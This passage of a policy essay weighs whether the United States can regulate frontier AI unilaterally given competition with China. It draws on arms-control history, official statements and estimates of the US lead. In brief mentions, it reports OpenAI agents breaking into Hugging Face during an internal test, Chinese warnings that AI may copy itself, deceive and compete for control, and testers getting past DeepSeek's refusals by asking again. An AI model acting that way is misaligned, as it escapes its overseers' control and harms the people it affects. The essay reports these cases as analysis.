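| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Medium | Two | None | Low | Deep cuts, disputed compliance |

The Soviet Union did not give up biological weapons, even though they had low military value. States agreed to limit battleships despite their high military value, but that treaty capped the number of ships rather than abolishing them, and it roughly preserved the ranking of the strongest navies. The limits states kept best were those on battleships and atmospheric nuclear tests, where violations were easiest to see.

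Visibility matters because it gives a state time to respond. Let *D* be the time a state takes to notice a violation, *R* the time it needs to respond, and *T* the time the cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. A limit is reasonably safe if

*D* + *R* < *T*

For battleships, *D* might be a year, and *R* and *T* might each be several years. For biological weapons, *D* was about 17 years, but *T* was effectively infinite, because the weapons could not have overcome the American nuclear deterrent.

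These cases are too few to prove a general rule, and they leave out all the weapons that states never tried to limit, but they still help show where limiting AI is likely to be difficult. The table scores two kinds of rule from 0 (bad for restraint) to 2 (good). One caps the computing power used to train the most advanced models, strictly enough to slow development. The other requires testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.

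| Condition | Strict cap on training | Duty to test and report |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | 0 | 2 |
| Visibility of violations | 1 | 0 |
| Number of parties | 1 | 1 |
| Civilian use given up | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of being cheated | 0 if AI is a superweapon, otherwise 1 | 2 |

The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because one bad enough score can ruin an agreement.

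A strict cap scores 0 on military value because governments already expect advanced AI to be important in war. Fear of losing control could improve this score, because a government that thought the next model would endanger its own citizens as much as its enemies would see less value in building it. Fallout similarly gave the superpowers a reason to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Testing and reporting requirements take little away from the armed forces and may give them more reliable systems.

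A cap scores 1 on visibility. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Technical checks might help distinguish the two. A capped company could also make better use of its permitted computing power, as navies did with cruisers, and better methods are harder to detect than bigger buildings. A testing duty scores 0 because a rival could hide a failed test or an incident as easily as the Soviet Union hid its anthrax work.

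The number of parties looks fairly favourable. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the leading models, so two governments could limit most of the work. The score is only 1 because more countries may train such models as training becomes cheaper, and because one holdout that lost control of its AI could do far more harm than France and China did by testing nuclear weapons after 1963.

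The biggest disadvantage of a cap on AI, compared with the earlier limits, is that it would also restrict civilian use. A ban on battleships did not deprive anyone of electricity or medicine. The Acheson–Lilienthal report tried to separate the dangerous parts of nuclear technology from the useful ones, but in AI the same model is often both dangerous and useful. Civilian use also makes cheating easier. The Soviet Union disguised much of its biological weapons programme as ordinary biotechnology, and a state could more easily disguise military AI as a commercial product. Requiring companies to test their models avoids most of the loss to civilians because companies can still sell what they build.

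How much a rival's cheating would harm us depends on premise 1. Suppose the rival would need nine months to turn a forbidden training run into a decisive advantage, and we would need four months to catch up. We would catch up in time if we noticed the run after three months, but not if we noticed after six. If AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence at all, a cheater would gain something more like an economic and intelligence advantage, which could be serious but would leave us time to recover. A rival that skipped its safety tests would gain much less, perhaps a few weeks on each model, and would run more risk of an accident.

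Being able to check on a rival matters most for a treaty, because each side wants proof that the other is complying. A state that acts alone already expects its rival to carry on, so it should care more about how much harm that would do. Nixon could therefore reasonably give up biological weapons even though he could not check what the Soviet Union did. Testing and reporting duties for AI resemble his decision, and a country could adopt them without waiting for anyone. A strict cap on training is closer to the proposals of 1946. A leading country that wanted to try one could make it conditional, as Kennedy did with his halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, and stay ready to resume.

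## Whether rivals would keep developing regardless

If advanced AI is a superweapon, a government that caps AI training alone takes a much bigger gamble than Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons, so it needs to know whether rivals would in fact keep developing (premise 3). Americans who make the arms-race argument almost always have China in mind, while Beijing sees the United States as the rival.

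A weak form of premise 3 is easy to defend, because China will obviously keep developing AI of some kind. But showing that an American limit would be self-defeating requires showing that China would keep moving towards the most dangerous systems, at close to its present speed, after the United States slowed down.

### How American officials use the argument

In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vice President Vance complained about regulation and, as Abiri records, warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. That May, Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting European-style rules. He asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how harmful it would be if companies needed government approval before releasing a model,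 and Altman said it would be disastrous. Two years earlier, Altman had told another Senate panel that a government agency should license the most capable models.

Two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Many of the laws dealt with matters such as deepfakes and automated hiring, which have little to do with who builds superintelligence first. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, since even Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, many senators who wanted to beat China cared more about protecting children online, or about their states' right to legislate.

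The Trump administration then pursued the same aim by other means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, also titled "Winning the Race", proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband grants from those states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. Alongside deregulation, the Action Plan told agencies to test advanced models for dangers to national security and to support research into controlling them.

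On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump responded the next day in Ireland, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but did not specify any, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins".

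Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until March, gave a fuller version on Fox News. He said that China had "already rejected" slowing down, and that the United States could not check whether China kept a promise about AI in the way it had been able to check Soviet promises about nuclear weapons. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he had warned in June that the United States led by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation. Sacks was combining premises 3, 4 and 5. Trump took the same position in November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

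A Chinese official who relied on these statements would conclude that the Americans will carry on whatever China does. American conduct has been less consistent. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which is hostile to regulation, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Citing Reuters, the article also reports that before the November midterm elections Cruz was negotiating with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block models it considered unsafe. The Democrats then won Congress and planned further AI bills. These bills are not law, but they make it risky for Beijing to assume that Washington will never restrain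 its own companies.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appealed to foreign competition when they advised the government on the Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American developers couldn't use copyrighted works.

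Google, as Abiri quotes it, described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". It too wanted federal law to override state laws, but it warned that export controls on chips could burden American cloud companies. Anthropic expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter chip controls, better security at AI laboratories, and government testing of models for national security risks. In June, Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt.

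Believing that a rival will keep developing advanced AI regardless doesn't settle what a government should do about its own companies. Anthropic took Chinese competition at least as seriously as OpenAI did, but it still wanted the government to test models.

### What Chinese leaders have said

In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always be under human control. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American chip controls (Wall Street Journal, carried in Mint, 2026). He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

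At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump boasted that the United States led the world in superintelligence. Xi told the same meeting that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth, and urged "the broad application of AI" in industry (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). In talks with Trump that day, he asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

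China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, sounded much more like an American official in an article of 13 September. He called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He listed threats to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the armed forces, and singled out the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which he said could turn software flaws into weapons against China. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to want equivalent Chinese models, just as Barrett, the Canadian MP, wanted defensive models for Canada.

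The day after Chen's article, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Sacks may have had this sort of reply in mind when he said China had already rejected the idea. But Amodei had also urged the United States to keep advanced chips from China and slow China's progress. Beijing was rejecting a slowdown designed to keep China behind, much as Germany rejected a naval holiday that would have preserved Britain's lead. Its reply is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer of equal limits, and even weaker evidence of what it would do if the United States slowed down alone.

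Yuyuantantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state media, said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. If that is Beijing's real position, American regulation is a condition for Chinese restraint, and refusing to regulate alone makes a joint limit harder to reach. But a government that only wanted its rival to slow down might say the same thing, and a social media post doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

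### China's own rules

Chinese officials have acknowledged in writing the danger of losing control of AI. In the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the country's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, and end up "competing with humanity for control". The 2026 edition, which came out the day after Chen's article, added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Companies don't have to follow the framework, so it is better evidence that officials understand the danger than that they would give up much to avoid it.

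China's rules on generative AI bind companies. The regulator published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then softened it considerably.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development as well as public services | Services to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
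| Forbidden output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Companies must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No specific fines, but other laws apply |

China's final rules still require models to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. China imposed these rules on its own companies while they were behind American ones and the United States had no comparable federal law. This was unilateral regulation, yet Chinese companies stayed within reach of their American competitors.

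China's rules show that it doesn't leave its AI companies alone, but they don't suggest that it would accept a cap on training. They mostly concern what the public sees, and a laboratory can still train as large a model as it likes. The changes between the two versions of the rules suggest that officials worried about slowing their companies down.

### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

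Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to race the United States to superintelligence. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already described the race narrative as a danger distinct from an actual race, since it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

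Some Chinese scholars also say their country has a different aim. In a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes an American path that concentrates money and computing power on ever better models, and a Chinese path that spreads AI through factories, public services and computing networks. His examples include a January 2026 Chinese policy on using AI in manufacturing.

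Lu treats the United States and China somewhat differently. He counts a 2016 White House report as early groundwork for AGI, although the report put AGI at least decades away. If general American support for AI counts as preparation for AGI, much of China's support should too. The absence of a word from planning documents is also weak evidence about secret military work.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence, since most of the leading ones let anyone download their best models. A government that expected the next model to give it a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let companies give away the current ones for long. Open release makes more sense as a way for companies that are behind to win foreign customers. This suggests that the Chinese government doesn't yet regard these models as superweapons, though it could change its mind about a more powerful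 one.

Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, it might think it is already competing in the contest that matters most. If Ding is right that national power comes from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy, then concentrating on adoption is a good strategy for overtaking the United States.

### The case that China is catching up and will not stop

The evidence that China would keep developing advanced AI regardless comes mainly from its companies and from its government's response to American models. When Anthropic revealed Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically, Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI said it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can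 improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including work on understanding how AI makes decisions.

Z.AI and several other Chinese companies say that their goal is AGI, so the wording of government plans is a poor guide to what China will develop. American AGI projects also began in companies, and a Chinese company could build a dangerous system even if Beijing never set out to get one.

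The Chinese engineers Mint describes seem less frightened than their American counterparts. Some regard an AI catastrophe as a distant concern and a rich country's problem, because their models trail the American ones. Zilan Qian, then at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, and added that Chinese researchers are less in the habit of studying AI's effects on society. If she is right about the first point, Chinese developers may become more cautious as their models improve, though perhaps only after they have built something dangerous.

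Military competition gives China a further reason to continue. Qi Haotian, in the Tsinghua collection, writes that neither China nor the United States is willing to look weak in military AI, and that each tends to respond to the other's new systems by spending at least as much. He thinks the two could "win the race but lose security". He also sees the rivalry as more than a security dilemma, because each side hopes to change the balance in its favour as well as protect itself. China might therefore continue military work on AI even if it no longer feared the United States.

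Other common evidence for Chinese momentum is much weaker. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, goes through several supposed Chinese advantages:

- China has many engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and power is of limited use to an AI laboratory that can't get enough advanced chips.
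- Chinese companies supposedly have more data. But Chinese accounts for only about 1.1 per cent of the content on the web, and improvements in AI increasingly depend on specialised data that Chinese laboratories still buy.

Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the obstacle is as much psychological as technical. Without a specific figure, premise 3 becomes a permanent reason not to regulate, because any lead can seem too small. But she mostly addresses the claim that China is about to win, and a country that is well behind and has no secret advantages can still refuse to stop.

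The two cases conflict less than they seem to on whether to regulate alone. China is probably not running a crash programme for superintelligence, so a modest American slowdown is less dangerous than Sacks suggests. But Chinese companies will probably keep improving their models, so an American law would not by itself remove the risk from Chinese systems.

### What China would do if the United States slowed down

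Nearly all this evidence comes from a period when American companies were moving as fast as they could. China's current pace may partly be a response to theirs, so the evidence doesn't show what China would do if American companies slowed down.

Rivals' current pace doesn't show how fast they could advance without a leader to follow. Followers can learn from the leader's published ideas, copy methods that have already worked, steal secrets, or train their models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist keeps up with another by riding close behind to avoid the wind.

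A simple model, with illustrative numbers, shows how much this matters. Measure progress in months of American progress at today's pace, and suppose that China is six months behind and keeping up. Its progress each month is

*i* + *k* × *G*

where *i* is what it would achieve alone, *G* is the gap in months, and *k* is how much it gains from each month of the gap by following. Since China is keeping up, *i* + 6*k* must equal 1. Many different combinations satisfy this.

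| China's own progress per month (*i*) | Gain from following (*k*) | If the US halves its pace | If the US stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | China catches up after 12 months | China catches up after 6 months |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | The gap shrinks towards 1 month | China catches up after about 9 months |
| 0 | 0.17 | The gap shrinks towards 3 months | The gap shrinks, but China never quite catches up |

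These three versions of China look identical today. Sacks's argument fits the top row, in which the United States loses a month for every month it delays. In the middle row, the United States could permanently slow to less than half its speed and stay ahead, because China overtakes only if the American pace falls below *i*. But halving the American pace would shrink the lead to a month, which would leave the United States less room to be careful.

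ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if China couldn't follow the United States so closely. If that is roughly right, it rules out the top row. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and that this strengthens the case for regulating without an agreement. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likewise argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. A column in the Hindustan Times, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though that is a very short time in which to measure such an effect.

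The model treats *i* as fixed, but politics could change it. An American slowdown might make Beijing less afraid and so less willing to spend on catching up. Its reaction to Mythos suggests this, since that American advance led it to push Chinese companies harder, much as Hiroshima led Stalin to turn a small atomic project into an enormous one. But Beijing might also see a chance to overtake the United States and double its spending, or decide that the slowdown was a trick, as Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have if the United States had held back on the hydrogen bomb.

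Whether rivals kept developing would depend partly on the form of the slowdown. If the United States limited its laboratories while tightening its restrictions on China, Beijing would have little reason to feel safer. Three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such restrictions can reduce what China gains by following, but they also encourage it to develop its own chips, which may raise *i* in the long run.

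In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes a loop in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions and faster development. The magazine has an obvious interest in blaming American restrictions, but the loop is a plausible example of how premise 3 can become true because people believe it.

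The United States could test whether China would keep developing advanced AI regardless by temporarily limiting training at home, and lift the limit if China sped up. This would provide much better evidence than closer study of Chinese speeches, which cannot settle the question. The United States would lose little if China's progress mostly depends on following American work, and would find out fairly early if it does not. The approach is close to Osgood's advice to take limited steps and watch the response. It would work only if American agencies could tell whether Chinese laboratories were changing pace, and the effects might take months to appear.

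### Who gains from talk of a race

Abiri attributes much of the argument's success to its usefulness to companies, which gain freedom from oversight, and to politicians, who gain a simple story. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further, calling the Chinese threat "a performative manipulation" that company heads and White House officials use to justify an unpopular industry. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

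The companies' requests in 2025 fit this suspicion quite well. OpenAI and Google both asked for rules that would suit their own businesses. Anthropic asked for government testing, which looks less self-serving, but chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors and do it little harm, since it doesn't sell to China.

People who play down the Chinese threat have interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it gains if Washington worries less about Chinese AI. Beijing wants the chips, which gives it a reason to describe its aims as peaceful and commercial. But a Chinese company seeking state support has a reason to promise that it will soon match the Americans. The Soviet biochemist Ovchinnikov got money for biology by promising weapons, and a similar calculation might partly explain Tang Jie's project.

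None of this shows whether premise 3 is true. Politicians who warned of a missile gap in the 1950s gained votes and were wrong. Edward Teller wanted a laboratory and a programme for the hydrogen bomb, and those who said the Soviet Union would build such a bomb were right. A speaker's interest is a reason to give his word less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as how many chips Chinese companies are buying and what their models can do.

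Chen's description of AI as the main battleground with the United States deserves more weight than Xi's remarks about international cooperation because it undercuts Beijing's efforts to have chip controls lifted. In November, Sacks attacked the federal approval of AI models that he expected Democrats to propose, predicting "a surveillance and censorship state". Someone with that objection would presumably oppose the law even if China stopped developing AI, so evidence about China is unlikely to change their mind.

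## What regulation costs in speed and how long a lead lasts

Premise 4 of the arms-race argument is that regulation slows a country enough that it loses its lead. Whether this is true depends on how many months ahead the country is, how many months each rule delays it, and how much its rivals rely on copying it.

### A four-month lead and a twelve-month lead

Suppose a country's companies normally release a new model every four months, and the country then adopts one of the rules below. Suppose also that a rival continues at its old pace and learns nothing from the leader. The table uses illustrative delays to show how much of the lead would remain after a year.

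| Rule | Months lost in a year | Left of a 4-month lead | Left of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published safety plans | 0.1 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Two weeks of tests before each release, while work on the next model continues | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Two weeks of tests before each release, while work on the next model waits | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| A licence for each model that takes two months to obtain | 4 | None | 8 |
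| A cap on computing power that halves progress | 6 | None after 8 months | 6 |
| A six-month pause | 6 | None after 4 months | 6 |

How much a country is slowed by the same tests depends on whether developers can work on the next model during testing. If they can, every model comes out two weeks late, but the delays don't accumulate. If they have to wait, each model takes four and a half months instead of four, and the total delay grows every year. Letting developers keep working therefore slows the country much less, but it does nothing about dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

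A twelve-month lead would last three years under the licence or two years under the cap. A four-month lead would last one year under the licence or eight months under the cap. Under testing and reporting, even the shorter lead would last several years.

The table is too pessimistic if the rival depends on copying. In the earlier model of a follower, if the rival would manage only 40 per cent of its present pace alone, a two-month halt in the leader's work would cut a four-month lead to about 2.3 months. The rival would then have less to copy and would slow down, so the lead would be back to about 3.7 months a year after the leader resumed, though it would not recover this way under a permanent cap.

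ChinaTalk applies similar reasoning to rules that delay a model's release but not its development. Suppose copying American models gives Chinese companies about six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies then have to wait six months longer to copy each one, so the gap between the best public models may not change much. The gap including unreleased American models might even widen. Spies and employees who leak information would reduce this effect, because they can pass on ideas long before a release.

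### How long the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one stays under its developer's control. The strongest open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies and the strongest closed ones from American companies, so the gap is also a rough comparison between the two countries.

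The four-month estimate is generous to open models. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open one. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores between the best open and closed models was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

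In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared only the cyber abilities of two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese developers had been catching up.

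Open models had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon repeat those advances. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, did not fully repeat them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the 32-step network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's software, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models succeeded in an average of 20. But it did complete the whole network attack in one of ten tries, which only a few closed models had done before.

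The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind, but DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

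| Comparison | Field | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, May 2026 (CAISI) | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, July 2026 (AISI) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

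The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth for general ability. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so the lead inside their laboratories may be longer.

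Months are a much more informative measure of a lead than percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, which it called the lowest on record. But scores on an easy test bunch together near the top, so anyone who wants to show a small gap or a large one can choose a test that does. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a set of science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96, while on a private programming test they scored 44 and 78.

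If the lead is six to eight months, a two-month licensing process would use it up in 18 months to two years unless China also slowed down. A two-week test that didn't delay other work would leave nearly all of the lead.

### Rules that lengthen a lead

Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to other countries. They slow a rival because a company with fewer chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments, or wait longer for results. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, yet leads by only about six and a half months.

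A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings. If computing power explained the whole lead and each doubling added the same amount to it, one doubling would add about 1.6 months, or about 3.4 months using ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. American companies could therefore give up half their computing power and lose perhaps two or three months of their lead, not half their progress. This is a rough calculation, since much of that computing power serves customers and better methods also contribute to the lead. But it suggests that the cap in the table, which halves progress, would have to be very strict.

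The evidence that chip controls work has become stronger. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the United States had tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. Citing Reuters, it said that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had allegedly delayed releases because it could get fewer chips. It estimated that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, though that estimate also depends on American companies getting better at preventing distillation.

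Abiri doubts that export controls give a lasting advantage. He points out that DeepSeek built a competitive model with chips weakened to meet the export rules, and he cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation at those affected. The study used measures such as research spending and patents at chip companies, so it is weak evidence of how fast Chinese AI developers progress. DeepSeek's success supports his view better because it shows that engineers can partly make up for weaker chips, though they might have got further with better ones.

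A security rule can also preserve more of a country's lead than it loses by slowing developers. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the leader's best model and closing the gap at once. If the leader is twelve months ahead, a rule that reduced the chance to 2 per cent would save an average of about one month of lead a year (0.08 × 12), more than enough to make up for a two-week delay to developers. With a four-month lead, the rule would save only about ten days, less than the delay. It might still be worthwhile, because a stolen model is dangerous in other ways.

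A company already has reasons to guard its models, but it doesn't bear the whole loss when a foreign army or a criminal gang gets one, so it may spend too little on security. This is an ordinary reason to regulate, and here regulation also helps the country keep its lead. Rules against distillation are harder to design because the company has to sell access to the model while keeping some customers from learning too much from its answers. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

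### Abiri's case that regulation costs little

The "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri attacks assumes a durable lead, rules that create drag, and a net gain in security from racing.

He cites a popular ranking as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. He also notes that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold over roughly two years, that researchers change jobs, and that companies publish models anyone can copy.

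This is good evidence that a particular ability doesn't stay exclusive for long, but the leader can stay ahead by developing new abilities while others match the old ones. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025, and by slightly more in early 2026. The American lead has therefore lasted for years, even though China soon matches each model.

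Abiri thinks a lead of months is not worth any permanent loss of safety. Sacks, who estimated the lead at six to nine months, drew the opposite conclusion, and 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts". Both inferences are incomplete. A short lead is easy to lose, but losing it matters only if it was worth something. Six months may be worth very little if military adoption takes years, but it could be worth a great deal if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

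Against the assumption that rules create drag, Abiri offers examples from several industries:

- In Britain, the financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". This shortened the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent.
- A meta-analysis of 58 studies supports the view that environmental rules encourage innovation, and Tesla grew up under California's requirements for zero-emission cars.
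- The median time the US drug regulator takes to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process.
- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent.

He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

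Most of these examples don't measure what premise 4 claims. The sandbox was faster than ordinary authorisation, but nobody compared it with having no authorisation. IBM was reporting on its own internal programme. The drug regulator became faster partly because it had more money and fixed deadlines, which would be useful for an AI regulator too, but its median review still takes longer than the American lead in AI lasts. Abiri also presents, as early evidence from AI regulation, a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets.

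The environmental evidence is the most substantial and has the same problem. California wanted cleaner cars, and its rule created a market for them. Companies that invented better batteries could sell them to all the carmakers that had to comply. A rule on AI safety might similarly produce better tests and monitoring, but it would not necessarily produce more capable models, and an innovation that takes ten years to pay for itself would not help preserve a six-month lead. Electric cars may even illustrate the risk, since BYD, which Abiri mentions alongside Tesla as a product of environmental standards, is a Chinese company.

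Abiri expects unregulated racing to worsen disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control. These fears are reasonable, but his argument about rapid copying also weakens the case for domestic rules. If a rival can match any American model within months and give it away, American safeguards will only delay misuse. The rival's own safeguards may not prevent it either, since AISI's testers got past DeepSeek's refusals by asking again.

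A delay still has value. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. So a safeguard on a leading model could be worthwhile even if it mattered for only six months. To protect people for longer, governments would also need to limit what developers elsewhere release.

### The case that rules do slow developers

The best evidence that rules slow developers comes from consumer software, where companies release products quickly and can leave a market easily. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) found that after the EU introduced its privacy law, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but such a large fall in new apps is hard to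 reconcile with the claim that regulation usually helps innovation.

Abiri responds by citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration. She may be right about why Europe has no company like Google, but the privacy law could also have slowed the companies Europe did have.

Regulation has also delayed AI releases. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it, as Abiri acknowledges. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months later than in the United States and Britain, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Engineers could keep working during both delays, but a company that can't release its product earns less and learns less from its users, which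 can slow work on its later models.

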